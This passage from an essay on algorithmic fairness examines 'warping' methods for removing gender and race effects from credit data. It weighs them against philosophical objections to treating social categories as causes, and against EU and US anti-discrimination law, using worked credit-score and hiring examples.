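What counts as direct discrimination can depend on the list. In the credit score example, suppose gender covers only what the application form records. Its direct effect is then 2 points, and its indirect effect through income is another 3. Someone who regards lower pay as part of what it is to be a woman in this society could count all 5 as direct. Mossé and colleagues have made this disagreement easier to identify but have not settled it.

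They also distinguish two causal explanations of discrimination, one that refers to a particular person's membership of a group and another that refers to the social norms that make the group what it is. Counterfactual fairness fits the first because it changes the woman's gender, while the FiND world is closer to the second because it changes the society.

### Does warping avoid the objection?

Bothmann and colleagues list "philosophical soundness" among the advantages of their method. Their rule assigns new values to the mediators and the outcome but not to gender, so they do not need to explain what it would mean to change someone's gender.

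The calculation that replaces an income of 28 with one of 37 requires no theory of gender, only two groups and their income distributions. Full warping also has an advantage over decomposition, because it corrects income and raises the woman's credit score by the same 5 points whether income is an effect of gender or part of it. Splitting the 5 points into 2 and 3 depends on that distinction, as do partially warped features, which require separate arrows that an analyst can remove one at a time.

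But the analyst still has to choose which features to warp, and the rule is to warp those that gender affects. This rule misses features that are part of gender. For example, family relationship accounted for most of the income gap in one analysis of the Adult census data. If being a wife is part of a woman's social position as a woman and not a consequence of her gender, then on a literal reading of the definitions, family relationship is not a mediator and would not be warped. To include it, the rule would have to cover features that gender either causes or partly consists of, and the analyst would need a theory of gender after all.

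Correcting only some causal paths still leaves the problem of treating race as a cause. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) considers whether keeping only the "fair" effects of race could answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection, and observes that such methods still switch race between white and Black at the top of a causal graph. Warping selected features avoids this switch, but someone must still decide which features race has shaped and which of its influences are acceptable.

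Matching ranks can also preserve the effects of the gender norms that warping is supposed to remove. If employers reward assertiveness in men and punish it in women, the most assertive woman may have a low income rank among women, and warping then gives her the income of a low-ranking man.

The modularity assumption matters here too, because warping takes men's incomes from the real world. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 men and 1,000 women and has 100 senior posts, 70 held by men and 30 by women. Warping women towards men gives women 70 posts too, which raises the total to 140. If gender had no effect and the number of posts stayed the same, each group would have about 50. Warping therefore promotes 40 women instead of 20 and leaves 20 men in posts they would not have had. Using the two groups' combined distribution as the target would fix this example, and Bothmann and colleagues do allow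 a target between the groups. In general, though, the analyst would need to know how men's careers depend on women's.

The claim to avoid the philosophical objection therefore holds for the warping operation but is too strong for its interpretation. A bank can say that warping gives women the incomes of men with equal ranks. To say that women would have had these incomes without the effects of gender, the bank needs the causal assumptions that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute. A defender could reply that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves hope for a society in which mathematics is no longer a male thing, and that the FiND world is a rough attempt to describe such a society.

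### Formal and substantive equality

Legal scholars also dispute whether to take the existing world as the starting point. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, distinguish two ideas of equality in European Union law. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, while substantive equality also requires attention to groups' existing disadvantages. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, though scholars disagree about what it obliges companies to do.

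Under their test, a fairness metric is bias-preserving if a model that correctly predicts every label in the historical data is guaranteed to pass it, and bias-transforming if such a model can fail it.

Suppose a bank approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women in the past. A model that reproduces those decisions perfectly makes no errors, so it passes any test of equal error rates. But it fails demographic parity because it approves men more often. This makes equal error rates a bias-preserving criterion and demographic parity a bias-transforming one.

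Bothmann and colleagues classify warping as bias-transforming, which makes sense because it changes the historical labels themselves. However, it does not transform every bias. In the credit score example, the one-point gap that comes from men's higher age remains after full warping, and if an analyst exempts career from correction, gender's influence on career remains too.

Wachter and colleagues particularly recommend conditional demographic parity, which compares groups after adjusting for a chosen factor such as salary. A bank that chooses salary leaves in place any effect of gender on salaries, which full warping would correct. They value such metrics because someone has to choose the factor openly. They do not consider bias-preserving metrics illegal, but a company that uses them where unjustified inequality exists may have to defend the results in court.

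### Two applicants with the same record

The bank needs a new applicant's gender to warp her record, and it then treats her differently from a man with the same record. In the partial warping example, full warping raises the prediction for a woman at career level 2 with an income of 30 from 0.50 to 0.66, while a man with the same record stays at 0.50. If the bank requires a prediction of at least 0.60 for a loan, only the woman gets one.

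Bothmann and colleagues would say the two are not equals, because she earns the average for women at her level, while he earns 4 less than the average for men at his. In *What Is Fairness?*, they also distinguish neutrality towards a protected attribute from affirmative action. Under neutrality, the attribute must not lower a person's claim to a loan, while affirmative action uses the attribute to raise it. They intend the FiND world as a form of neutrality.

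A court may instead look at how the correction works. The bank has improved her record because she is a woman and left his unchanged because he is a man. Whether this restores her position or gives her an advantage depends on the estimate of what she would have earned, which nobody can check.

### European law

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Companies can justify such a rule if it is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. This justification resembles the business necessity defence in American law, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim in *What Is Fairness?* that many current laws require the removal of every path.

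The man in the example could complain of direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify. The bank's best defence might be positive action, the European term for affirmative action. Wachter and colleagues cite an equal split between Catholic and Protestant police recruits in Northern Ireland as a lawful example, and note that EU courts allow positive action within limits.

Three employment cases show where the Court of Justice has set those limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because employers still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that could favour a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. Warping is automatic, and it can rank a woman above a man who is better qualified according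 to the real records. The bank would have to persuade a court that the warped record is the better measure of her qualifications.

In lending, a private bank would probably also need support from national law, because the EU directives on race and on access to services let member states adopt positive action. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exemption that had let insurers use statistics to charge women and men different premiums. A court that rejects sex-based pricing even when the statistics are accurate may be reluctant to accept sex-based corrections that depend on an untestable assumption about ranks.

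### American law

The risk is greater in the United States. Mossé and colleagues quote a 2020 Supreme Court decision on Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Court's test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If only the gender on the woman's application is changed, and her career and income stay the same, her prediction falls from 0.66 to 0.50 and she is denied the loan. If only the man's gender is changed, he gets a loan. An employer that warped job applicants' records in this way would be making decisions that depend on sex under the Court's test.

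Title VII also has a broader standard. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out that an employer can break the law if sex was a motivating factor, even when other factors also influenced the decision. A 1991 amendment forbids employers to adjust employment test results, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex, and warping an applicant's test score would be such an adjustment.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. A lender might once have argued that it corrected its data to avoid disparate-impact liability under the Act, but the 2026 change to the Act's regulation weakened this argument. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard did not concern banks. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call the ruling vaguely worded and expect years of litigation over what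 it prohibits.

The constitutive objection also applies to these legal tests, because a court that changes one thing at a time assumes that sex or race can be separated from the rest of the record. The objection may be a reason to reform the law, but it would not protect a bank today.

Warping is safer when it is used to audit a model and individual applications are left unchanged. Bothmann and colleagues propose their method for both diagnosis and correction, and Wachter and colleagues also distinguish testing a system from making decisions with it. A bank could warp past records, find that one lending rule accounts for much of women's disadvantage, and replace that rule for everyone. The new rule would not use an applicant's gender, although a court might still ask why the bank adopted it.

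### When equality makes people worse off

The choice of reference group can also lower outcomes for the better-off group. In the credit score example, if a bank with a fixed cutoff warps men towards women, it will refuse many men it now accepts and approve no additional women.

Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. The Hertie School's announcement of a talk by Mittelstadt lists it among the ways fair machine learning can lead to morally and legally problematic decisions. Wachter and colleagues mention the legal scholar Sandra Fredman, who appeals to human dignity to rule out treating everyone equally badly. The definition of the FiND world contains no such principle, so an analyst who wants to avoid levelling down has to add one.

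Choosing men as the reference group reduces the problem but does not remove it. When Bothmann and colleagues did this with the German credit data, some older men's predictions still fell, because the model had learned from different data. A 57-year-old man's predicted chance of being a good risk fell from 0.91 to 0.87 with residual warping, and a 68-year-old man's fell from 0.42 to 0.33 with fairadapt.

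If the bank has money for only 100 loans, every additional loan to a woman means one fewer for a man, whichever reference group the bank uses. This is not levelling down, because the woman benefits. Wachter and colleagues accept that traditionally advantaged groups may lose out when resources are scarce, and they argue that EU law can permit this if the measure is proportionate. Refusing a man a loan would be much harder to justify if the refusal helped nobody.
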